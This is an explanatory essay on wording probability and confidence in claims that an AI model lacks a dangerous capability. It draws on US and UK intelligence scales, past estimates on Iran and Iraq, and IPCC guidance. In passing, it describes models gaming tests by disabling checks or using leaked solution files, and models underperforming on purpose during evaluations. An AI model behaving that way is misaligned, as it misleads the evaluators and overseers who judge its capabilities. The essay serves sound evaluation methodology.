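# Probability and confidence terms for claims that an AI model lacks a capability

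## What an inability claim says, and what probability terms add

An inability claim is a statement that an AI model lacks a given capability. AI developers and government institutes make such claims after testing a model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a biological weapon. Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. A finding that a model falls below a threshold allows the developer to proceed without those safeguards.

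Intelligence analysts and climate scientists also have to report judgements that their evidence does not settle, and both professions have written rules for doing so. They use verbal scales, which are fixed lists of terms such as "unlikely" and "very likely" with a numerical range for each term, and they keep separate terms for how good the evidence is. Before asking whether such a scale suits an inability claim, it helps to know what the claim asserts. Take the sentence "this model cannot carry out a multi-step network attack unaided". It could mean any of these:

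- The model failed at such attacks in a test, with the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts that the evaluators gave it.
- No method of drawing out the model's abilities that is available within a stated period, say the next six months, would make it succeed.
- No one will achieve such an attack with the model.

The claim about the test reports something that happened, and the evaluators can back it with their logs. The claim about available methods also covers prompts that nobody has tried and tools that someone may build next month, so it can turn out false even if the model has not changed. The claim about outcomes depends on people as well. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks was "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled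 people would have to stay in the loop. That judgement is about what attackers will manage with any model, so no test of a single model could establish it.

One of these propositions can easily be true while another is false. If no available method would make the model succeed, it will also fail any sound test, but a failed test does not show that every other method would fail. A capable model may never be used in an attack, because its developer restricts access, safeguards block the request, or nobody with a motive tries. An attack may also succeed with help from a model that could not carry it out alone, if a skilled person does the steps where the model gets stuck.

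### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and effort that evaluators use to get a model to show what it can do. *Best Practice*, 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), treats elicitation as an experiment in its own right. Evaluators change the instructions, format or settings, observe the effect, and record each change and the reason for it.

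The Network's list includes settings that are easy to overlook, such as how much reasoning the model does before it answers, how many attempts count towards a pass, and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. Results can also depend on which company runs the model, since providers may serve the same model in a compressed form or with a shorter limit on the text it can take in. The Network notes that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. The guidance covers automated tests with questions and graded answers. It mostly leaves tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps, to other documents because they raise further problems, such as the design of the software around the model. A network attack calls for an agent, so an evaluator testing for that ability can make more kinds of mistakes.

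The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. Standard tests cap the computing power an agent may use, and in mid-2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap changes the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. When a model fails a capped test, the cap may therefore be the reason, rather than a lack of capability. Evaluators also have no standard way to correct for the gap. In a 2025 post on its own methods, UK AISI described elicitation as "part science, part craft" and said that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another. The gap measured on last year's model is therefore a poor guide to the gap on a newer one.

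Elicitation can also overstate what a model can do, as happens when evaluators adjust their prompts on the same questions they later report. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% of the set for tuning, and 20 to 30%, unseen until the end, for the reported result. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded. That record is useful for an inability claim because it shows which methods the word "cannot" covers.

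### Why a failed test gives weaker grounds than a successful one

One genuine success refutes the claim that no available method would make the model succeed, but no number of failures can prove it, because an untried method might work. Many methods will always be untried, since there are so many possible prompts, tools and training runs.

Successes need checking because models sometimes find the answers online, disable a failing check or come upon a solution file left in the test environment. The Network therefore tells evaluators to read the transcripts. Once evaluators have ruled out a shortcut, a success shows that the model can do the task, though it is little evidence of how reliably the model would repeat it. A failure has more possible explanations. The model may have misread the instructions, put its answer in the wrong format, refused because of its safeguards, run on a faulty installation,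 or behaved differently because cues in the prompt suggested a test. Each of these can produce the same score as a real lack of capability.

What would have to be true for a failed test to support the general claim? Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions about tests of existing models:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
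- The test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous task, so that a model which fails at the stand-in must also fail at the real thing.
- The elicitation was adequate.

Failure on a stand-in task is weak evidence of inability if the real task can be done another way. For example, a model might fail to break into a practice network because it cannot exploit a certain software flaw. If a real attacker could get in with a stolen password instead, the failure has little bearing on real attacks.

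How much elicitation is adequate depends on the danger. For misuse by people, evaluators need to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people they worry about could. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be feasible where evaluators can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. For a model that might cause harm on its own, evaluators would have to come close to the limit of its abilities and rule out that it underperforms on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart did not see how anyone could justify assuming they had done this. They concluded that where developers cannot justify their assumptions, nobody should draw inferences about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

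On that view, most inability claims would be reduced to reports of test results. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were arguing for regulation that halts development when the assumptions lack support. Their rule makes sense as a standard for safety arguments, but it seems too strict as a rule about evidence. If a serious attempt to elicit a capability fails, the estimated probability that the model has it should fall, though not to zero. How far it should fall depends largely on the miss rate, which is the probability that an evaluation comes out negative when the model has the capability. Some doubt remains in any case, and a probability term expresses how much.

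### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable it is that a stated event happens or a stated proposition is true. Confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Suppose a commuter and a visitor each put the chance of the 8.10 train running late at 20%. The commuter has taken it every working day for three years and kept count, while the visitor arrived in town yesterday and is relying on a remark from the hotel porter. Their likelihoods are the same, but confidence is high for the commuter's estimate and low for the visitor's. One late train should therefore shift the visitor's estimate a good deal and the commuter's hardly at all.

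The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) makes the same distinction between probability and confidence. Its confidence ratings describe how sound and stable the foundations of a judgement are, and can also show how susceptible the judgement is to change. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice because, as the US National Intelligence University has pointed out, the factors that matter for a probability matter equally for the confidence level attached to it. In tests of AI models, for example, poor elicitation is a reason both to raise the estimated probability that the model is capable and to trust that estimate less.

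In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the terms for intelligence reports in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which applies likelihood to "an event or development". A capability is not an event, so this wording fits inability claims awkwardly. The UK wording fits them better because it also covers the likelihood that a statement is true. Under either wording, the percentage describes the assessor's uncertainty, not the model's success rate. A model that succeeds at the attack in one attempt out of ten is capable but unreliable, and its 10% success rate does not mean there is a 10% chance that it is capable.

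A probability term also needs a definite proposition. *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines likelihood as an assessment of "some well-defined outcome". "The model cannot carry out a network attack" is not well defined until the speaker specifies whether it is about the test, the available methods or the outcome in the world. A probability term adds almost nothing to the claim about the test, since the evaluators already know the result. In the other two claims, it replaces an unqualified "cannot" with a stated degree of doubt.

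*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) allows flat statements where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) makes one when it says it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. A set of failed tests on a new model will rarely provide evidence that strong.

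### Two senses of "calibrated"

The IPCC calls its likelihood and confidence terms "calibrated language". Each likelihood term has a fixed numerical range, so "very unlikely" means 0 to 10% whoever writes it. The confidence terms have no numbers. Forecasters use "calibrated" differently. A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often her statements turn out true. For example, about 20% of the statements she gives a 20% probability should be true.

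An institute could use calibrated language and still make poorly calibrated judgements. Suppose it judges a hundred times that a model is "very unlikely" to have some capability, using the ICD 203 range of 5 to 20%, and forty of the models later prove capable. The fixed range is still useful, because without it nobody could have counted the errors. ODNI makes this connection in the directive, where clear meaning allows a later check on accuracy.

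For AI, the later check is difficult. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no track record in forecasting what future models would be able to do. Inability claims are also difficult to check because their errors come to light unevenly. A later success shows that a claim was wrong, but the lack of one may be because nobody tried very hard, in which case the evaluators' record will look better than it is.

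### The low end of three scales

The table lists the lower terms from ICD 203, the yardstick of the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which the NCSC uses, and the IPCC scale. The UK ranges come from government guidance of March 2025. The IPCC set its ranges in 2010 and kept them in its 2021 summary.

| ICD 203 | PHIA yardstick | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|
| No term below 1% | No separate term below 1% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
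| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Extremely unlikely (an optional extra term): 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40 to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |

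"Unlikely" covers a different range on each scale, and the three ranges overlap only from 25 to 33%. If an evaluator puts the chance that a model can carry out the network attack at 40%, that is "unlikely" under ICD 203, a "realistic possibility" on the PHIA yardstick, and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. A reader who saw these phrases in three separate reports would probably not realize that they described the same estimate.

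The ICD 203 range matters most for inability claims. When an agency that follows the directive writes that a model is "unlikely" to have a capability, it means a chance of at least 20%, which can be as high as 45%, or almost even. For a capability that would call for stronger safeguards, even a 20% chance is a lot, and a decision-maker might well act differently at 20% than at 45%. The IPCC's ranges nest inside one another, so its "unlikely" has no lower limit and also covers an outcome with a 1% chance. In the Fourth Assessment, the IPCC used the same word for 10 to 33%, so the range has changed even within one organisation.

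The PHIA yardstick has gaps between its ranges. Defence Intelligence (2023), the intelligence arm of the UK Ministry of Defence, explained that the gaps are deliberate and avoid a false impression of accuracy, though an analyst whose estimate is 7% or 22% must still pick a neighbouring term. The yardstick is also asymmetric, which affects how one can phrase an inability claim. Under ICD 203, "likely that the model cannot" (55 to 80%) and "unlikely that the model can" (20 to 45%) mean the same. On the PHIA yardstick, "likely" runs from about 55 to 75%, so "likely that the model cannot" leaves a chance of about 25 to 45% that it can. That range covers all of "unlikely" and part of "realistic possibility".

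## The US intelligence standard and its trouble with confidence

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would attack Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board behind the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

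Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* in 1964 to argue for a small, fixed vocabulary. The board members' failure to understand one another disturbed him more than the chairman's misreading. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but intelligence data were too inexact for such fine distinctions. They then started from the odds and kept five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible", with no adjective in front of it, for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate.

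Two of Kent's footnotes matter for inability claims. In one, he noted that "could" had long been both a synonym for "possible" and shorthand for having a capability, as in a radar that the Soviets "could develop". "The model could carry out a network attack" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the model is known to have this ability, or only that nobody has ruled it out. In the other footnote, Kent considered a 30% chance that something important is the case. The correct term in his table is "improbable", but he thought the word would sound much more negative than the writer intended.

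Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", held that a writer can convey only a general sense of such uncertain matters, and that many readers would miss a more exact meaning anyway. Kent conceded there was truth in this and dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary. When the CIA later republished the essay, it added a note that Kent's efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail".

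### The 1976 trial of percentages and letters

Kent's table rated only likelihood. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US Department of Defense, began a trial of two separate ratings. In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material, with A for high, B for medium and C for low. The trial's main advocate was Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who disliked phrases such as "it is believed". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial's history through declassified records and interviews.

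At the end of the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. The 17% response rate makes the survey weak evidence of what readers in general wanted, but DIA acted on it. In July 1976 it extended the percentages to all major judgements in its short current reports and dropped the letters. The letters may have failed because readers didn't know what else to do with a C, given that an analyst with poor sources would already have moved the percentage towards the middle.

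The percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years. Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why they ended, but he considered the departure of their sponsors among the most important causes. Ellsworth left in January 1977, and DIA's director, General Samuel Wilson, left seven months later. Demand for percentages was also modest. In a CIA study of April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, hardly anyone objected to the usual "probably" and "likely". Some analysts worried that numbers would make a hunch seem more precise than it was.

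Don Mathis, a DIA analyst who wrote some of the reports, blamed poor training and the agency's failure to consistently track the accuracy of its judgements. The failure to track accuracy is the most serious of these reasons for anyone who wants to put numbers on inability claims, because an agency that does not count its errors cannot find out whether the events it rates as 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

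### The rules in ICD 203

Congress took up the problem again in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the failed estimate on Iraq's weapons. It required regular checks on how well intelligence reports expressed uncertainty. ODNI issued the first version of ICD 203 in 2007 and replaced it in 2015. The 2015 rules on uncertainty come to this:

- For likelihood, analysts must use one of two rows of seven terms, which share their numerical ranges. One row runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", the other from "remote" to "nearly certain".
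- ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the rows. A report that does mix them must carry a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same.
- Analysts should explain what makes them uncertain, for example the age or amount of their information, gaps in it, or the nature of the question. They should also explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions.
- Where appropriate, they should name indicators, which are developments that would raise or lower the uncertainty.
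- They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

The ban on combining probability and confidence dates from 2013, when Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the people who write the main joint reports and the president's daily briefing to put the two in separate statements. Senior officials had complained that confidence statements were confusing. Kent had noticed a related problem half a century earlier. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75%, a reader who takes "we believe it is likely" literally might multiply them and get 56%, which is not what the writer meant. A reader of "moderate confidence that Iran probably" can make the same mistake.

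The ban is narrow. An analyst can comply by putting the likelihood and the confidence level in separate sentences, and the ban does not apply to a sentence that gives only a confidence level. ODNI lists what confidence may be based on, such as the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but it sets no test for "high", "moderate" or "low". The technical amendments to the 2015 text do not change the rules on likelihood and confidence. They concern annual training in the standards and the office of the ombuds, who handles complaints about biased or politicised analysis.

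### The 2007 Iran estimate as a set of inability claims

Intelligence agencies have long had to state that someone lacks a capability. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates for all the US agencies, made several such statements about nuclear weapons in *Iran* (2007). It published the estimate's main judgements in December 2007, before the ban on combining the two scales. The table separately lists the confidence, likelihood and date given in each judgement. INR is the State Department's intelligence bureau, which disagreed with the other agencies on one point.

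| Judgement | Confidence | Likelihood | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran does not have a nuclear weapon | Moderate to high | None given | At the time of writing |
| Iran has not obtained enough fissile material for a weapon | Moderate to high | None given | At the time of writing |
| Iran has not itself produced enough fissile material | High | None given | At the time of writing |
| Iran will be technically capable of producing enough highly enriched uranium | Moderate | Very unlikely | Late 2009, the earliest possible date |
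| The same capability | Moderate | Probably | 2010 to 2015 |
| The same capability, in INR's view | None given | Unlikely | Before 2013 |
| Iran will not be technically capable of producing and reprocessing enough plutonium | High | None given | Before about 2015 |

The firmest claims of inability give no likelihood. On plutonium, the council judged "with high confidence that Iran will not be technically capable" before about 2015. It warned in an explanatory box that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong, but it gave no number or term for that risk, so readers can't tell how likely it thought Iran was to have the capability by 2014. Today's ban on stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence would not fix this, because the sentence contains no likelihood to move. "High confidence that the model cannot" also omits how likely it is that the model can.

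The judgement on late 2009 has the opposite fault because it puts all three elements in one sentence. The council judged with moderate confidence that late 2009 was "the earliest possible date" for Iran to have enough enriched uranium, "but that this is very unlikely". The moderate confidence could apply to the claim that Iran could not do it sooner, to the claim that even late 2009 was very unlikely, or to both. If the council had split the sentence, it would have had to specify which claims its confidence applied to.

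The dates, however, work well. Together, the judgements on uranium form a rough timetable: very unlikely by late 2009, probably between 2010 and 2015, and, as all the agencies accepted, perhaps not until later. INR's dissent is easy to place on it. The dates also turn a capability into something that Iran would reach at some point, which fits the phrase "event or development" in ICD 203. Without the dates, these judgements would clash with the council's high confidence that Iran had the capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually if it decided to.

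The council added that it could not rule out that Iran had acquired a weapon, or enough material for one, from abroad. In ordinary English, "could not rule out" doesn't indicate how likely something is. According to the box, it refers to an "unlikely, improbable, or remote event" that deserves a mention because of its consequences, while "might" and "may" could mean that the council was unable to judge the likelihood. Anyone who skipped the box would probably have taken all three terms as synonyms.

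#### How readers lost the scope of the claim

The best-known judgement in the estimate was that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program" in autumn 2003. In a footnote, the council defined the program as weapon design, weaponisation and covert uranium work, which excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment, the main target of US policy. In *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a case study for the CIA, Treverton (2013) described how the claim of a halt drew attention away from both the footnote and the judgement that Iran was keeping the option of a weapon open. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory", and President Bush wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded.

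Senior intelligence officials repeated the estimate's main findings many times up to early 2012, and nobody retracted them. Although the agencies had chosen their confidence levels carefully and defined their terms, most readers misunderstood what Iran had stopped doing. This was partly because the decision to publish came late. The council had written for senior officials who knew the subject, and had put the changed judgement first, as its standards encouraged. Treverton thought the estimate should have opened with a prominent warning about what it did not cover. He also noted that the published judgements did not explain that the supply of fissile material, rather than weapon design, would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb.

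An evaluator runs the same risk by writing "the model cannot carry out network attacks" and explaining only on page 40 that this means attacks without human help, on three practice networks. People will quote the claim without the explanation, so the limits need to be in the same sentence as the claim.

### The 2002 Iraq estimate

The council had defined its terms in 2007 because of an earlier failure. King (2003), a member of Congress, reprinted the declassified parts of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in *Key Judgments*. These parts list selected judgements under "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence but do not explain what the levels mean.

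The agencies listed "when Saddam would use weapons of mass-destruction" and whether he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda under low confidence. These are questions, and the list gives no answers that the low confidence could describe. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, although elsewhere in the same text they admitted having "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile. After the invasion, the allies found no such weapons. The agencies also had high confidence that they were not detecting parts of Iraq's weapons programmes. They had some reason for this, since Iraq had hidden weapons work before, but it meant that a lack of evidence did little to weaken their belief. An evaluator who took every test a model failed as a sign of hidden ability would have the same difficulty changing her mind.

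The estimate's one clear inability claim turned out to be right. The agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. But the list misstated the rest of the claim. In the main text, the agencies wrote that without material from abroad, Iraq "probably would not be able to make a weapon until 2007 ...", because it lacked experience with centrifuges and would struggle to get equipment. In the list, Iraq was "likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009". This version omits the condition and the reason, and it presents the earliest likely date for a weapon as the date by which Iraq would likely have one.

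### The critique from the National Intelligence University

By 2019 the agencies had used defined confidence levels for more than a decade. A National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI in 2024, reviewed the results using information up to April 2019. Most agencies used the council's three levels, but they disagreed on how to assign them. All gave the most weight to the quality of sources. Some also considered the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance of deception. The same judgement could therefore get "high" from an agency that looked mainly at its sources and "moderate" from one that also considered deception.

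The confusion between confidence and likelihood dates back to at least 1984, when a committee on weapons and space systems drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that matched expressions of likelihood with numerical ranges. After the 2015 directive, agencies kept revising their guidance, and the National Intelligence University concluded that separating the two scales had not ended the confusion or the disputes. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and readers learn very little from a confidence level if most judgements get the same one.

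The university offered four options and asked its readers to choose:

- Reinforce: keep the levels and agree on clear criteria for all agencies.
- Refine: rebuild the levels, because an idea from statistics may not have survived the move to qualitative judgement.
- Replace: find another way to measure and convey uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

It expressed doubt that better guidance would be enough, because there were signs that the concept itself was at fault. Treverton had already described a possible replacement, which the agencies used in a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union. They set out four scenarios for the next year on a single page, each with a rough probability, and gave the most likely one no more space than the others. The scholars Friedman and Zeckhauser found no other example of this style among 379 declassified estimates.

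An experiment on ICD 203 as a whole suggests that even shared written criteria leave individual reviewers a lot of room to differ. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a detailed rubric based on the directive's standards. The raters had two hours of training and practised until they seemed to share an interpretation. Individual scores still had poor reliability, but scores averaged across groups had good to excellent reliability, and Marcoci and colleagues advised using at least three raters. The raters were humanities postgraduates rather than intelligence officers, and the figures refer to total scores, so they do not show how well people agree on confidence levels in particular.

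### Can a near-certain judgement rest on low confidence?

The university used two invented countries to illustrate the link between the two scales. It considered it plausible to state "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, but nonsensical to state "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with low confidence. Treverton argued instead that because confidence and probability are different things, analysts should be explicit about probabilities "even with low confidence". Whether the university or Treverton is right depends on what low confidence means.

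Suppose it means that the estimate could easily change. An analyst who reasons consistently cannot expect new evidence to push her estimate in a particular direction, because if she did, she ought to change the estimate now. Today's figure therefore has to equal the average of the figures she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to end up at each. Say she puts the chance of invasion at 97%, which leaves 3% for no invasion. Let *q* be the chance that new evidence will bring her estimate down to 50% or less. In those cases she would give "no invasion" at least 50%, so

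*q* × 50% ≤ 3%, and *q* is at most 6%.

If she had started at 70%, the same calculation would allow *q* to be as high as 60%. The university is right on this meaning, because "probably" leaves much more room for a change of mind than "almost certainly", which leaves hardly any.

Now suppose that low confidence means poor sources, which is close to the National Intelligence Council's definition. If an analyst's only source on Sylvania is one doubtful report, she cannot reasonably say that it will almost certainly invade tomorrow. But she can reasonably say that it will almost certainly *not* invade tomorrow, because she knows that countries rarely invade their neighbours on any given day. The university's example pairs near certainty with low confidence, which is nonsense when the prediction is that a rare event will happen but makes sense when the prediction is that it will not.

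ODNI counts an analyst's understanding of the topic towards confidence, so her general knowledge may mean that her confidence was never low. That is a fair reading of the directive, but an agency that relies mainly on its sources would still call her confidence low, and the directive does not settle which reading is right.

Inability claims usually have the negative form. "There is almost no chance that this model can design a working missile; confidence is low" could make sense for a small model that the evaluators have barely tested, if all similar models fall far short. But the evaluators cannot use low confidence to express a doubt that belongs in the likelihood. If they think there is a 20% chance that better elicitation would make the model succeed, they must put the chance that it has the capability at 20% or more. "Almost no chance" only covers probabilities up to 5%, so it would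 be wrong at any confidence level.

### Rewriting the network-attack claim

The sentence "this model cannot carry out a multi-step network attack unaided" breaks none of the rules about terms, because it contains no terms. It would still fall short of ICD 203, since it gives no likelihood, no basis and no date. A version that follows the directive might look like this, with invented test results:

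> It is very unlikely that any elicitation method available before April 2027 would enable the model to complete a multi-step attack on a defended company network without human help. The institute has moderate confidence in this judgement. The model failed all 60 attempts on three practice networks, with prompts and tools that experienced testers had prepared. The testers did not fine-tune the model and capped the computing power for each attempt. The judgement assumes that a model which fails on these networks would also fail on a real one. If real networks have easier ways in, a successful attack is more likely. The institute would reconsider if the model completed the final stage under a larger cap, or if new agent software enabled similar models to succeed.

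The original is 10 words long and the new version is well over 100, but most of the added text states decisions that the evaluators had already made and not reported. The first is which claim they are making. The judgement about available methods goes well beyond the result, which is 60 failures. The new version keeps the two separate, as ODNI asks analysts to do with information and judgement.

The evaluators then have to choose a term. "Very unlikely" means a chance of between 5 and 20%, and a developer who was happy with "cannot" may not like "up to one in five". To say "almost no chance", the evaluators would have to believe that fine-tuning and a larger computing budget would make almost no difference, and they have tried neither. The judgement expires at the deadline unless someone renews it. The institute also names the indicators in advance, which makes it harder to explain away a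 later success as a special case.

The weakest part of the new version is the word "moderate". The National Intelligence Council used it for information that is "credibly sourced and plausible" but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. That definition suits reports from informants, whose honesty is in doubt. Nobody doubts the logs of 60 failed attempts, but it is unclear how much they show about untried methods, and neither the council's definitions nor ICD 203 includes a test for that. An institute could therefore write "high" or "low" here, depending on whether it graded its evidence by the quality of its records or by the range of elicitation.

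## The IPCC's two scales for evidence and likelihood

IPCC authors get more guidance on choosing between "medium" and "high" confidence than US intelligence analysts do. In the 2010 guidance note, Mastrandrea and colleagues have authors rate the evidence and the agreement separately, then derive confidence from the two ratings. They also describe findings for which authors should give no probability, and some for which authors should not give a confidence level either.

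The note replaced looser arrangements. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, only the physical scientists used such terms in the IPCC's First Assessment. By the Fourth, the working groups on physical science, impacts and mitigation could each choose their own approach. The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and recommended that all three adopt the mitigation group's method of rating the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement.

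### From evidence to confidence

Authors who follow the note work through these steps:

1. They decide early how to treat uncertainty. Each author should ideally write down a view before the group talks, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.
2. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, by its type, amount, quality and consistency. Theory, data, models, expert judgement and an understanding of mechanisms all count as types of evidence.
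3. They rate agreement as low, medium or high.
4. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high".
5. They state a likelihood if they can quantify the uncertainty.
6. They write a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning, so that a reader can see where the rating came from.

When evidence is robust and agreement is high, IPCC authors give a confidence level or a probability. When only one of these conditions holds, they still give a confidence level or a probability if they can, and otherwise report only the two ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings.

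Converting the two ratings into a confidence level involves judgement, so two teams with the same pair of ratings may arrive at different levels, as long as confidence tends to rise with both ratings. The IPCC asks authors to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern and to explain why they include such findings. Confidence levels are not meant to be read as probabilities, a change from the Fourth Assessment, in which the IPCC attached odds such as "about 8 out of 10" to them.

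### When authors may state a likelihood

A likelihood can come from statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. How much authors may report depends on what they know:

| What the authors know about a quantity or event | What they report |
|---|---|
| It is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are obscure or hard to measure | The ratings of evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
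| Its direction (up or down) but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise the two ratings, plus confidence in any assumption that matters a great deal |
| A range for it | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence alone |
| The probability of an event or of a range of outcomes | The likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
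| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

Authors may omit the confidence level when it is high or very high, so a likelihood given without one implies at least high confidence.

The note also forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An evaluator who has no idea whether a model could carry out a network attack would therefore break this rule by calling the capability "about as likely as not."

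Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from not fully understanding how a system works. In a well-known example, the Fourth Assessment did not assess the rapid flow of ice sheets, though it noted the omission. *Uncertainty* observes that levees built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise are very different from levees built for the top. An evaluator makes a similar omission if she gives a probability that covers only the elicitation methods she has tried and mentions in a footnote that she did not try fine-tuning.

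Later guidance has not changed these conditions. The Fifth and Sixth Assessments both used the 2010 note, with slight elaborations, and the IPCC did not revise it between the two so that the reports would be consistent. Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) still cite it as the basis for confidence statements in *Background material*, which they wrote for an IPCC workshop as work on the Seventh Assessment began. The IPCC has not endorsed that paper.

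### A finding from the Sixth Assessment

The Sixth Assessment drew on three studies to estimate how much of the warming from pre-industrial times to the decade 2010–2019 was caused by humans. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) sets their results side by side. Ribes and colleagues estimated 0.89 to 1.17°C, Gillett and colleagues 0.92 to 1.30°C, and Haustein and colleagues 0.94 to 1.22°C.

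The evidence consists of published studies that use different statistical methods, together with a long-established physical understanding of how greenhouse gases trap heat. It would almost certainly be rated robust. Agreement is also high, since all three ranges include everything from 0.94 to 1.17°C. Because the IPCC can give a range, it may also give the range's likelihood. It took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that contains all three estimates, and called this range of 0.8 to 1.3°C "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%.

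Each of the three studies had reported a 90% range, which would have justified "very likely". The IPCC had made the same reduction in the Fifth Assessment, for warming from greenhouse gases alone, and said this allowed for sources of uncertainty that the studies had not covered. For example, the studies used climate models to estimate the effect of each cause, and there is no perfect way to allow for the errors in those estimates.

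Even these studies are not fully independent. Gillett and Ribes each co-wrote the other's study, and all three teams had to explain the same observed warming.

### Two readings of how the scales relate

In a 2019 special report, the IPCC stated that Arctic sea ice had "very likely" shrunk since 1979 for every month of the year. This could mean that the authors were at least 90% sure that it had. It could also mean that a statistical analysis gave a figure of at least 90%, in which case the authors would still need to state how confident they were in the analysis.

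Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, note that some IPCC authors treat the two scales as interchangeable, while others see confidence as a separate judgement on the quality of a likelihood estimate. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* takes the second view and classes likelihood as direct uncertainty and confidence as indirect. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* comes close to the first view when it calls "medium confidence" broadly equivalent to "more likely than not".

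If the two scales measure the same thing, "very likely (medium confidence)" contains two different answers to one question. If they measure different things, both terms add information, and a likelihood given alone is incomplete unless the reader knows the rule about implied confidence.

In interviews with a dozen people who wrote the 2019 special reports on land and on the ocean and ice, and with two members of the IPCC's elected bureau, most interviewees kept the two scales apart. One, however, said that "very confident" and "very likely" express similar levels of trust in practice. Those who kept the scales apart disagreed about whether a likelihood needs a confidence level next to it. One feared that using both would confuse writers as well as readers. Another's team had projected glacier melt with fairly simple models. The team had the numbers for a likelihood but wrote "medium confidence"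 instead, and the interviewee admitted that they had not done this consistently.

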